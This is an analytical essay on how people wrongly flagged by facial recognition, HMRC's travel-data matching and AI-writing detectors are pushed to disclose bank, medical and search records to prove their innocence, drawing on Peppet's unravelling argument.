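An alibi does not always help at the time of arrest. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but officers still held him in custody for nearly ten hours.

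Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the footage and his picture that he was not the suspect. That comparison required nothing from him, and somebody could have made it properly before the arrest. Thames Valley Police say an officer compared the images beforehand and thought they matched. The force denies that the arrest was unlawful, though it accepted that bias in the software may have contributed. Research commissioned by the Home Office had found that, at certain settings, the software that police use across the country produced false positives for 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces.

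His picture was in the police database only because he had been wrongfully arrested in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack. Police have now taken a second picture, which could make him appear in more searches. He sometimes needs security clearance for government work and has to answer questions about past arrests, so he must keep explaining both arrests to people who would otherwise never have known about them.

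### What an alibi gives away

Formally, neither Lipps nor Choudhury had to prove anything, because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the accused can remain silent and wait for it to fail. But Lipps could not pay the $100,000 bond, and while she waited she lost her home and her car. Anyone in that position has a strong reason to show the police their bank records. Kylese Perryman, who sued over a misidentification in Minnesota, told the ACLU of Minnesota, "I feel like I had to prove my innocence."

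English law also pressures suspects to disclose an alibi. Police warn them on arrest that staying silent may harm their defence if they later rely on something they could have mentioned. American defendants have a stronger right to silence, but in federal cases the prosecution can demand advance notice of an alibi, including the names and addresses of supporting witnesses. The Supreme Court upheld a similar Florida rule in *Williams v. Florida* (1970). An alibi can therefore expose other people too, such as a married man's lover or a friend who has no immigration papers.

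How much a person has to disclose depends on the accusation. A record covering one evening may be enough to answer a burglary charge. Lipps faced charges over several thefts across two months, and her bank records helped her by showing both where she was and that she had no unexplained money. Showing that she had no unexplained money required disclosing every deposit in the account, so she could not black out everything except the purchases that showed where she was.

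Bank records show that somebody used a card, but a relative could have borrowed it, and a person in Fargo can order a delivery to Tennessee. Someone who doubted the purchases might then ask for phone location data. Fargo police concluded that the new evidence left it "not definitive" whether Lipps was involved, and prosecutors dismissed the charges without prejudice, which means they can file them again. Her lawyers have since collected more alibi evidence. One of them, Dane DeKrey, said they had asked for a specific admission that she played no part in the frauds and had not received it (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

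She may lose more privacy through her lawsuit. She says she has received treatment for trauma, anxiety and panic attacks, so the city could seek her treatment records, much as xAI could in the Grok case. Her shopping is already public because Greenwood had to describe it to explain why she was innocent. Her purchases of cigarettes and pizza were fairly harmless to disclose, but someone else's account statements for the same week might show a payment to an abortion clinic.

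Other innocent people would have had nothing to show, particularly those who pay in cash and keep their phones off. A patient who was in hospital has an excellent alibi, but using it means disclosing a medical record. A man working illegally might be able to prove where he was with a timesheet that could get him deported. Jail makes evidence harder to gather, since a prisoner can't search her own phone or log in to her bank. She depends on a lawyer or relative to do that and to get footage from shops before they delete it.

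### Whether police should look first

Lipps argues that Heck should have reviewed travel records and financial transactions before seeking a warrant. Wessler suggests that police could have checked her alibi or obtained a warrant for her phone's location history. *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy which the Fargo Police Department issued the day after Zibolski admitted the errors, treats a match only as a lead and forbids arrests based solely on one. It also requires officers to document other evidence supporting the identification, such as interviews, phone data and bank records.

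An earlier check would have been far better for Lipps. Police would have read much the same bank statements, but she would have kept her freedom and her home. For other people on a candidate list, however, the check would be a new intrusion. If a search returns ten people and detectives obtain bank records for all of them, they read the finances of at least nine innocent people (assuming one culprit), who may never find out. These people also lose any chance to choose a less revealing record to disclose.

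The law restrains this unevenly. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Fourth Amendment does not protect records that a bank holds about its customers, so police can often get them with a subpoena. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) generally requires a warrant, and therefore probable cause, for phone location history. If a face match alone is too weak to justify an arrest, it may also be too weak to justify the location search that Wessler proposes, in which case police would need other evidence first.

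Police often have ways to check a face match that reveal very little about the suspect. According to Wessler, police in the Lipps case had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA. Comparing fingerprints would have shown whether Lipps handled the card without revealing what she ate, and if Tennessee already had her prints on file, it would have required nothing new from her. Detectives could also have shown the surveillance footage to someone who knew her, though that would have revealed the accusation to that person. Calling Lipps would have let her decide what to show them, but if she had been guilty, the call might have prompted her to destroy evidence.

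So checking first moves some of the intrusion from the person arrested to everybody on the list. It still seems the better rule, provided that police start with evidence they already hold and request private records only for the few candidates who remain. It also helps someone who has no bank transactions to show where she was. She would have no alibi after an arrest, but if detectives must find corroboration first, the missing records give them no grounds to arrest her.

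Fargo's policy sets no such order, and it gives a review of open social media accounts as one example of further evidence. The detective had already done such a review before the prosecutor charged Lipps.

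## Proving residence to the UK tax authority after a data-matching error

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, already held records that could have cleared thousands of the parents it accused of moving abroad. Between August and October 2025 it opened enquiries into 23,794 child benefit claimants and stopped their payments because Home Office travel data suggested that they had left the UK and not returned. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were still eligible, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

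The Home Office's automated data matching compared two sets of records and returned the people who met a fixed test, without using a learned model. Parents still faced the same problem as someone contesting an AI fraud flag, because HMRC turned a system's output into an accusation and asked them to disprove it. HMRC says it made no automated decisions, since its staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. If that is right, the GDPR's right to contest solely automated decisions would not have helped the parents, just as Facewatch says it does not help shoppers.

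### How a short trip looked like emigration

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. They can usually spend up to eight weeks abroad before payments stop, or 12 in exceptional circumstances such as a death in the family (Toth, 2025, *HMRC froze 23,000 families’ child benefit over incomplete travel data*). HMRC relies on claimants to report a move abroad. After a claim for a newborn, it may hear nothing more until the child turns 16, so payments to a family that emigrates can continue for years.

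The Digital Economy Act allowed the Home Office to share travel data with HMRC but required a pilot first. In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office matched them with airline data and identified 4,262 people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 606 after checking other records, then opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61% ineligible.

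Most of the travel data was Advance Passenger Information, which airlines send to the Home Office before a flight. It includes people who booked a seat and then cancelled or missed the plane. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems hold none on people arriving. The Home Office had told HMRC not to decide anyone's residence from the travel data alone.

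In data like this, a five-day holiday with no recorded return looks the same as emigration. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes "Maria", a mother in Belfast who flew from there to Italy but came home through Dublin and across the land border, where there are no UK passport checks. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports two more cases. Michael Boylan's family flew from London to France and returned by ferry, but the matching covered only flights. Simon Pilbrow flew to Vienna and back through Heathrow, and HMRC still had no record of his return.

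Cancelled trips caused a different error, in which the data showed a departure that never happened. Jessica Paine, a lecturer on the Isle of Wight, was booked to fly to Mexico for work in March 2024, but the trip was postponed and she never checked in. HMRC later wrote that she had left the UK that month, as The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reports. The National Audit Office also found incorrect records and records attributed to the wrong person, which may explain why HMRC told Tina Pearson, who has no passport, that she had moved to Spain.

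Northern Ireland had the worst results. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September 2026 letter that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible (Marks, 2026). Officials had already documented gaps in the data on travel between the UK and Ireland.

The rollout also covered apparent absences over the previous five years, whereas the pilot had covered 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Because of the longer period, HMRC questioned some parents about absences from before their child was born, and others had to find proof of trips taken two years earlier.

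### The payroll check HMRC dropped

Employers in the UK deduct income tax from wages and report the payments to HMRC through Pay As You Earn (PAYE). During the pilot, experienced staff searched PAYE records for signs that a claimant had kept working in the UK during or after the apparent absence. These checks cleared 527 people, about 13% of those whose matches HMRC investigated, before anyone wrote to them or stopped their money.

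For the rollout, HMRC moved the check to the end of the enquiry. It had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The check does take some judgement, since a company director can stay on a UK payroll while living abroad. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) said the change was made "to streamline the process".

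Staff working on the scheme made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change.

After complaints mounted in October, HMRC trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the check. By mid-November it had cleared 5,327 people and restored their payments automatically. More than a fifth of the suspended claimants had therefore lost their benefit while HMRC held evidence that they were working in the UK.

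That number only approximates the harm. The simpler check favoured claimants, so it may have cleared a few who really had moved. It may also have missed people who had sent in their own proof before HMRC looked at their payroll records. In a later answer, also headed *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026) said HMRC could not completely separate those two groups.

Some parents had told HMRC where to find evidence of their residence. Pilbrow, who works at Tesco, pointed out that his PAYE records would show he lived in the UK. Sharna Vincent had booked a holiday in Portugal but became seriously ill and could not go. She told the helpline staff that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, but said they "weren't interested".

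The payroll check would not have cleared everyone. Paine is self-employed, so she files her own tax return. Cerys, a music teacher, took a day trip to Amsterdam that left no record of her coming back. Her universal credit records showed she was in the UK, but another department held them. HMRC has since examined other sources, including self-assessment tax returns, benefits data and credit reference data, but found none that reliably improves its judgement of who lives in the UK. Searching more of these sources could spare parents some paperwork, but a credit file also shows a person's debts.

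### Bank statements, school letters and medical records

HMRC's letter gave parents a month to prove that they lived in the UK. It asked for four kinds of evidence:

- three months of bank statements
- tickets or booking confirmations showing when they left and returned
- a letter from the child's nursery, school or college
- a recent patient summary from a doctor or health visitor, the child's immunisation records, or a hospital appointment letter

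Anyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) also received a 14-page form with 73 questions. Of these, 32 were about the claimant and child, 27 were about the claimant's partner, and 14 were about whether the claimant habitually lived in the UK. HMRC had learned from the pilot that some people who moved to Europe kept their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and it needed more information to identify them. But it also sent the form to British families who had been on holiday in the area. The form for other destinations had 18 questions, and anyone who had been away for less than eight weeks could sign a declaration and skip the rest.

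Sally, her partner and their three children were about to fly to Italy in July 2024 when one of the children had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. Staff refused to let the family board. More than a year later, HMRC stopped her payments for all three children because its records showed that she had taken a one-way flight. O'Carroll reported in The Guardian that Sally rang the helpline and explained what had happened, but that HMRC still wanted the form, three months of statements from all her accounts, and letters from the NHS and the school.

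Sally still had to send HMRC other information after telling it about her child's seizure. The airline could have answered the accusation directly by confirming that the family never boarded, without mentioning the seizure. But after so long, it might no longer have had the record.

James Willis, an electrical engineer from Devon, had made a brief trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. To restore the benefit for his two-year-old son, he had to look for the boarding passes. "I don't really need reminding of that time," he told The Detail. His son had not needed a doctor since January, so Willis felt bad about asking a busy surgery for what he called a "pointless letter". HMRC told him it could take up to ten weeks to restart payments once it had his documents.

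Paine "very begrudgingly" sent printouts of all her bank statements and medical records, and considered it a breach of privacy to have to show the records to strangers at HMRC. Boylan said HMRC was asking for more information than his French wife had needed to provide in her application when she became a British citizen a few years earlier.

A patient summary can help show that a child lives in the UK, but it may also list diagnoses and medicines that are irrelevant to child benefit. HMRC later dropped the medical and school letters from its requirements, which suggests it could have managed without them. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants, which covers the paperwork but not the loss of privacy.

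### Why the share of eligible families kept changing

HMRC's published count of eligible claimants rose sharply over the winter and then fell.

| Date of figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | Not given | Not given |
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 17,048 (72%) | About 1,100 | 5,600 |
| 13 March 2026 | 13,700 (58%) | 9,600 | About 500 |
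| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 | About 100 |

The first two rows come from The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, and the January count comes from Sledge's *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* (2026). The October share was low mainly because HMRC had decided few cases by then. The next two shares were too high because HMRC had wrongly included cases it screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks now puts the eligible total for November at about 10,800.

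The April figure of 59% combines the 5,327 people cleared by payroll records with 8,829 who satisfied HMRC in other ways. The National Audit Office mentions only "over 8000" eligible claimants in its press summary, apparently leaving out the payroll group.

HMRC made most of its findings of ineligibility late, with the total rising from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that the people in the 5,600 cases open in January had not responded to letters, phone calls or other contact, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country.

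A family's failure to reply is some evidence that it has moved, because emigrants may never see a letter sent to their old address, and a parent still in the UK has a good reason to complain when the money stops. But Pearson ignored her letter because she thought it was a scam, and contacted HMRC only when her payment failed to arrive. Other parents may have decided that £26 a week was not worth sending a set of medical records. The ineligible total does not separate people who refused to send documents from people who had emigrated. After the pilot, claimants overturned around 14% of the findings of ineligibility on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

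### HMRC's case for the scheme

Overpayments through fraud and error cost about £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on child benefit, and unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes. HMRC argues that travel data lets it question fewer than 2% of claimants, and that the alternative is asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. That would involve millions more people. A short declaration would reveal much less about each of them than a bank statement, but a dishonest claimant could lie on it.

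The pilot also gave HMRC reason for confidence. HMRC found 61% of the people it investigated ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. It projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the Treasury's usual minimum of £3. But these results came from a pilot that included the payroll check, which HMRC then removed.

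HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The saving per ineligible claim was almost exactly what HMRC expected, at around £6,300, but it found about 9,500 such claims instead of the 20,475 it had assumed.

The estimated return of 14 to 1 includes some smaller compliance projects and predates the cost of fixing the rollout. It also leaves out the time parents spent gathering documents and the privacy they lost. But even half that return would be more than double the Treasury's minimum, so HMRC could probably have waited for staff who knew how to check payroll records and still met that minimum.

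HMRC deserves some credit for acting within two to four weeks after the problems emerged. It stopped opening new enquiries, apologised, backdated payments and gave people another four weeks to reply. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, nearly one for every enquiry. By April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC treats the small total as a sign that few people had a bad experience. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, and a parent who had already handed over medical records might not want to send more evidence, this time of her distress.

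HMRC also began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. This made the process much less intrusive, but it may have let some ineligible people keep their benefit. Including those cleared by payroll records, HMRC found that 54% of the matched people it investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the difference to the phone calls, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of proof. The longer search period may also have contributed by bringing in more old trips.

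The auditors concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways to find fraud, but that it had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to. The Treasury Committee called HMRC's conduct "cavalier". Sana Farrukh of the campaign group Privacy International objected to any use of travel records, calling it "function creep", the gradual extension of data collected for one purpose to other purposes. A better payroll check would not address her objection, because the Home Office would still be searching parents' travel records for HMRC.

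### Asking before suspending payments

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it stopped suspending payments at the start of an enquiry. Parents now have at least a month to answer its first letter. If they do not reply, HMRC suspends the benefit and gives them another month before making a final decision.

Under the old process, a parent who hesitated to send medical records went without the benefit while she decided. Now she can ask why HMRC needs a document, or wait for an airline to send a replacement ticket, while the payments continue. The delay costs HMRC little. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, an extra month of payments to someone who has emigrated comes to less than £120, which HMRC can try to recover.

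HMRC also changed whom it investigates and what it asks for:

| | First rollout | Second rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | After suspending payments | Before writing to the claimant |
| Travel data | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Northern Ireland residents who left through Ireland | Included | Excluded |
| Children born after the apparent absence | Included | Excluded |
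| First form | 73 questions for European trips, 18 for others | 15 questions |
| Evidence of residence | Bank statements, travel records, school letter, medical record | Bank statements, travel records |

Claimants can send their evidence online, and the new form allows for people who did not travel as planned. An advice organisation had suggested asking about this because some people the system flagged had never taken the flights. HMRC has kept the 73-question form, but sends it only when a claimant's first reply suggests that the withdrawal agreement may apply.

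Bank statements are still on the list, although they are probably the most revealing item for many parents and advice organisations objected to them when HMRC consulted on the new letters. Someone who cancelled a trip still has no return ticket to send. One of the organisations also thought the one-month deadline was tight because HMRC's post can take weeks to arrive.

At first, HMRC opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week and checked the quality of every case. Marks told the Treasury Committee in September that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650 of them. Nearly half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants, a share Marks compared with 39% in the first rollout.

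Much of that improvement comes from a change in who is counted. The 39% includes the 5,327 people whom HMRC cleared using payroll records after suspending their payments, whereas the new process removes such people before an enquiry begins. If they are excluded, about half of the closed cases in the first rollout were also ineligible. The restored check spares many innocent families a letter, but early results suggest that a family that receives one is still about as likely to be eligible as not.

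The new rate could rise as HMRC closes more cases, because in the first rollout it made most of its findings of ineligibility months after opening the enquiries.

The scheme is now part of HMRC's normal work. Marks expects it to save less than the £350 million the government estimated in 2024, and HMRC is discussing with the Home Office how to make up some of the difference. One proposal is to search a longer period of travel history. Marks promises safeguards against investigating the same person twice or questioning an absence from before the benefit began. But a longer search could still require parents to document older trips, and they are less likely to have kept boarding passes for those.

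## Proving authorship after an AI detector's accusation

When a university accuses a student of submitting a chatbot's work, usually no third party saw the essay being written. The best evidence of who wrote it is therefore in the student's own notes, drafts and devices.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes emails in which academic integrity officers at Australian Catholic University asked students for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use. A paramedic student sent dozens of pages. The case against the student rested on one report from Turnitin's AI detector, which had highlighted 84% of the essay. The student said that the officers had no search warrant, but that when the alternative is repeating a unit, "you just do what they want".

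Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job.

### What the ACU figures show

Internal documents seen by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for academic misconduct at Australian Catholic University (ACU) in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but would not tell the ABC how many students ACU had wrongly accused. She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. But the documents suggest that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

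About a quarter of the 6,000 referrals, or 1,500, were dismissed, some of which may have concerned other kinds of misconduct. Neither a dismissal nor an upheld allegation proves whether a student cheated. Later accounts often described all 6,000 referrals as false accusations. The Daily Perspective's *How Australian Universities' War on AI Cheating Became War on Trust* (2026) wrongly gives 90% as the share of cases that were overturned or unsubstantiated, when it was the share that involved AI. Landymore's *University Using AI to Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating With AI* adds that officers demanded "entire" search histories, which the ABC did not report.

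The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Broadley said that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If only 600 of the 6,000 referrals did not involve AI, ACU can have confirmed at most about 600 non-AI breaches and a similar number involving AI. That would leave about 3,300 referrals that it neither dismissed nor confirmed. Some may have ended in a lesser finding of "poor academic practice", and some AI referrals may have led to a different charge, such as inventing references. Alternatively, the total may be too high, as Broadley says.

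Australian Catholic University (ACU) switched off Turnitin's AI detector on 17 March 2025 but kept Turnitin's separate check for copied text. ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) describes the change as a pilot. According to Bergin, the university had known of problems with the detector for more than a year. Broadley said ACU had also stopped asking students for notes and search histories.

### What a detector score measures

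AI detectors look for statistical features that are common in machine-written text. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) names two, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *n* words of an essay the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, if every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Burstiness measures how much the writing varies from sentence to sentence. Chatbots and many careful writers both tend to produce predictable, even prose.

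Teachers can easily misread the percentage that Turnitin reports. Australian Catholic University's staff guide, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, explains that the figure is the proportion of the work that the software classifies as AI-written. The paramedic student's 84% therefore meant that the software had flagged 84% of the essay, not that there was an 84% chance the student had cheated.

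A score also does not show whether the student broke a rule. A high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed, as UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out. In *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*, Borek (2026), a director at Turnitin, reports that 53.6% of Australian submissions contained at least some AI, a category that includes grammar checking and citation support. That figure depends on the accuracy of the detection used to produce it.

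A student accused of plagiarism can open the source and compare it with her essay, but a detector provides no source. When the paramedic student asked ACU for more evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. Running the essay through another detector would do little to resolve the dispute, since that detector may look for the same features.

### How accurate the detectors are

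The accuracy figures that critics cite most often are old. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* cites a 2023 Stanford study in which seven detectors misclassified more than 61% of essays by non-native English writers but hardly any by native writers, and a 2024 test on 805 samples in which detectors averaged 39.5% accuracy on unmodified AI text. Neither gives the error rate of a detector in 2026. The suggested reason for the Stanford result may still apply. People writing in a second language often use shorter sentences and a smaller vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable.

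AI use is common in coursework, so false alarms should make up a smaller share of flags than in a search for terrorists. But even a fairly accurate detector will flag some honest students.

More recently, several universities have lost confidence in the software. Aformeziem reports that Waterloo dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025 and Curtin in January 2026. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) describes a similar trend in the United States. These decisions suggest that administrators doubt the scores would hold up if challenged, though they don't measure the software's accuracy.

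Universities that still use detectors commonly tell staff not to rely on a score alone. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* (2025) gives this advice, and iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating* reports the same position at the University of New South Wales. The rule is sensible, but it leads staff to look for more evidence. If they look for formulaic phrasing, they may only be responding to the same features that produced the score, much as the Fargo detective confirmed a face match by looking at the same face. Teachers' own judgment is also unreliable. The University of Sydney cites a 2024 study in which experienced teachers identified only 38% of AI-generated texts. The student's own records are therefore the most useful independent evidence, so a rule meant to protect her can increase the pressure to hand them over.

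### What a student's records reveal

| Record | What it may show about the essay | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | How the text grew, and any large pasted blocks | Deleted passages, friends' comments, the hours she keeps |
| Notes | Reading and planning | Diary entries, or details of a patient from a work placement |
| Internet search history | Sources she looked up | Health worries, job applications, religion, sexuality |
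| Chatbot history | What help she asked for | Questions about her relationships, money or illness |
| Messages to classmates | Discussion of the essay at the time | Other people's names and private affairs |
| Earlier essays | Her usual style | Experiences she described for a different teacher |
| Medical or disability records | Why there are gaps in the work, or why the style is unusual | Diagnoses, medication, a bereavement |

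The student's search history is among the most intrusive items in the table, and it is weak evidence. Times Higher Education's *AI 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students* (2026) describes a survey in which 84% of Australian students said they used AI tools at least occasionally, so a visit to a chatbot's website is little evidence that she used AI for a particular essay. The absence of a visit doesn't show that she wrote the essay without AI, because she could have used her phone. To rule out AI use, she would have to submit the history of every device she could have used, and the panel would still have to trust that she had deleted nothing. The essay's version history discloses far less and is much better evidence.

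Students may also disclose private facts to explain why they cannot take part in a misconduct process. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* describes an autistic student in England or Wales who sent a panel details of how they had planned their essay. The student also told the university about anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement to explain why they could not attend the hearing. The panel gave the essay zero after comparing it with earlier work, some of which it had not shared with the student. The ombudsman found that the panel had not properly considered the planning evidence, and the university later decided that there had been no misconduct.

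Sometimes a university requires very little disclosure from the student. Farrago's *The Algorithm on Trial* describes a University of Melbourne student accused in March 2026 over an essay submitted four months earlier. Turnitin had classified more than half of the essay as AI-written, and its referencing was inconsistent. The hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of one question, about why the writing might have looked machine-made. The university dropped the allegation the next week.

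### Peppet's unravelling argument

A university can say that students are free to keep their records private. The law professor Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that this kind of control gives little protection, because once some people disclose favourable information, others have to follow. He illustrates the process, which economists call unravelling, with sellers of oranges:

1. Each seller has a closed crate holding up to 100 oranges. The buyer can count them only after delivery, but there are stiff penalties for lying.
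2. A seller with 100 oranges says so, because the buyer would otherwise assume that there were fewer and pay less.
3. The buyer now knows that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up too.
4. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until silence suggests an almost empty crate.

Suppose a detector flags 400 students, 100 with each kind of record below. A panel finds against a student if it thinks AI more likely than not wrote the essay. It judges each silent student by the average probability among all students who are still silent.

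| Best record the student has | Share who used AI | Share of AI users among the silent before this group discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Full version history | 5% | 40% |
| Several drafts | 20% | 52% |
| A few notes | 50% | 68% |
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |

If everyone stayed silent, the panel would clear them all, since only 40% used AI. But students with full version histories have good reason to send them in and end the investigation sooner. Once they do, 52% of the remaining students used AI, and the panel would find against a silent student with several drafts. She now has to disclose her drafts only because other students disclosed their histories. Students with a few notes soon do the same. The last 100 students have nothing to send, and the panel finds against all of them, including 15 who wrote their own essays.

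Peppet recounts how one of his students learned that another job candidate was telling employers she did not want children in the next five years. The student felt invaded, because every other woman applying now had to say something similar or let employers draw conclusions from her silence. ACU's guide formalized the same kind of inference from missing information by listing "very short editing times (with no drafts)" as an indication of AI use.

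### Writing trackers

Some students now prepare their defence before anyone accuses them. In the survey of Australian students, 52% put a false accusation of cheating among their top three fears about AI. Writing-tracking software records how a document develops, so its author can later show when she typed each passage and what she pasted in. Borek says Turnitin's version shows teachers revision timelines and where a student used AI, so students can demonstrate responsible use. In a comment below Aformeziem's article, Stephen Langston describes another such tool, free from October 2026 to anyone who wants to show how they wrote a document. Both have a product to promote, and neither offers evidence of how often the records clear innocent students.

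Trackers make evidence of authorship easy to collect and share, which makes essays more like Peppet's crates. In *The Quantified Self* (The Health Care Blog, 2011), Peppet wondered whether people might one day be obliged to track themselves, for instance to prove that they were good parents. A student who runs a tracker creates a detailed record of how she works, even if nobody accuses her. If most students in a class run one, a student who doesn't may have to explain why.

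Unravelling is not inevitable, and Peppet identifies several limits on it. The first is the burden of disclosure. A student who drafts by hand, dictates or shares a computer may find tracking impractical, and one whose deleted paragraphs describe an assault may refuse to show them. If enough honest students stay silent, silence becomes weaker evidence of guilt. In the example above, if everyone with a full version history kept it private while students with drafts or notes disclosed theirs, only 45% of the silent students would be AI users, and the panel could no longer find against them for their silence.

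Silence is also ambiguous when people may have nothing to disclose. Peppet considers a seller who doesn't know how many oranges are in a crate and cannot prove that he doesn't know. A student who never saved a draft similarly cannot prove that she has none, and her explanation becomes less believable as word processors save versions automatically.

The argument also assumes that the buyer can verify what the seller discloses. The University of Sydney warns that common AI tools can generate drafts and revision histories. A student can also retype a chatbot's essay by hand and produce a plausible typing record, while an honest student who writes in a notes app and pastes in the result produces a suspicious one. If a panel understood that these records can mislead, it would give them less weight, and students would have less reason to collect them. Otherwise, it would clear some students who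 cheated, and everyone else would still be under pressure to keep records.

Social norms can slow the process too. Peppet cites a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that did not require scores from the SAT, an American admissions test. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores, perhaps because they considered the test unfair. Students might similarly agree not to hand over their search histories, but Peppet doubts that norms will protect information that is worth money to the person disclosing it. A student who might have to repeat a unit has a strong incentive to hand theirs over anyway.

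Peppet also expects rules against asking for records to achieve little, because people with good records will volunteer them. ACU's decision to stop requesting search histories is an improvement, but a frightened student can still send one. The University of Sydney goes further by telling staff not to treat silence or missing drafts as evidence of guilt. This removes the reason to disclose if panels follow it.

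### What universities may ask for

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, which must show misconduct on the balance of probability. The ombudsman published the note with six case summaries on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. Universities should give the student all relevant evidence, including detector reports. If they rely on a file's metadata, they should explain what they think it shows and let the student respond.

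The note also says it can help to ask explicitly for notes and drafts. It doesn't mention search histories, so it neither endorses nor rules out ACU's past requests for them. Data protection law may separately limit such requests.

Inviting a student to submit drafts helps only if the university considers them. In another case from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, a postgraduate accused over invented references supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university upheld the allegation without showing how it had weighed this evidence, and agreed to reconsider only after the student complained to the Office.

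The University of Sydney says teachers who require drafts must state this in the assignment instructions. This is fairer than asking months later, when a student may have deleted them, but it means everyone in the class has to submit drafts, including students nobody would have accused.

### Distress among accused students

Students have to decide what to disclose while under considerable strain. Amanda White and Guy Curtis described a study of accused students in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, published by the University of Western Australia in September 2026. In 2024, they asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a misconduct investigation, and 22 said yes. According to UTS, which published the same article, more than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation,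 a level found in about the top 2% of the general population. Half reported severe depression, and only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress.

The study had only 22 participants, so one person's answers move a percentage by almost five points. Participants were recalling how they had felt, and the researchers had no scores from before the accusation. White and Curtis are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause of the distress, but a student who was already unwell may be more likely to make a mistake that leads to an investigation. The study covered every kind of misconduct, not just AI use, and did not separate innocent students from guilty ones. It gives some reason to think that investigations are very distressing, but does not measure the effect of a false AI accusation or of having to disclose private records.

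### Oral questioning

A university can also question the student about her essay in an oral examination, or viva. This can require much less disclosure than sending in files, because she only has to discuss the work she submitted. It also sometimes produces clear evidence. In one case the Office of the Independent Adjudicator did not uphold, a student admitted to the examiners having used AI to help write a dissertation without declaring it.

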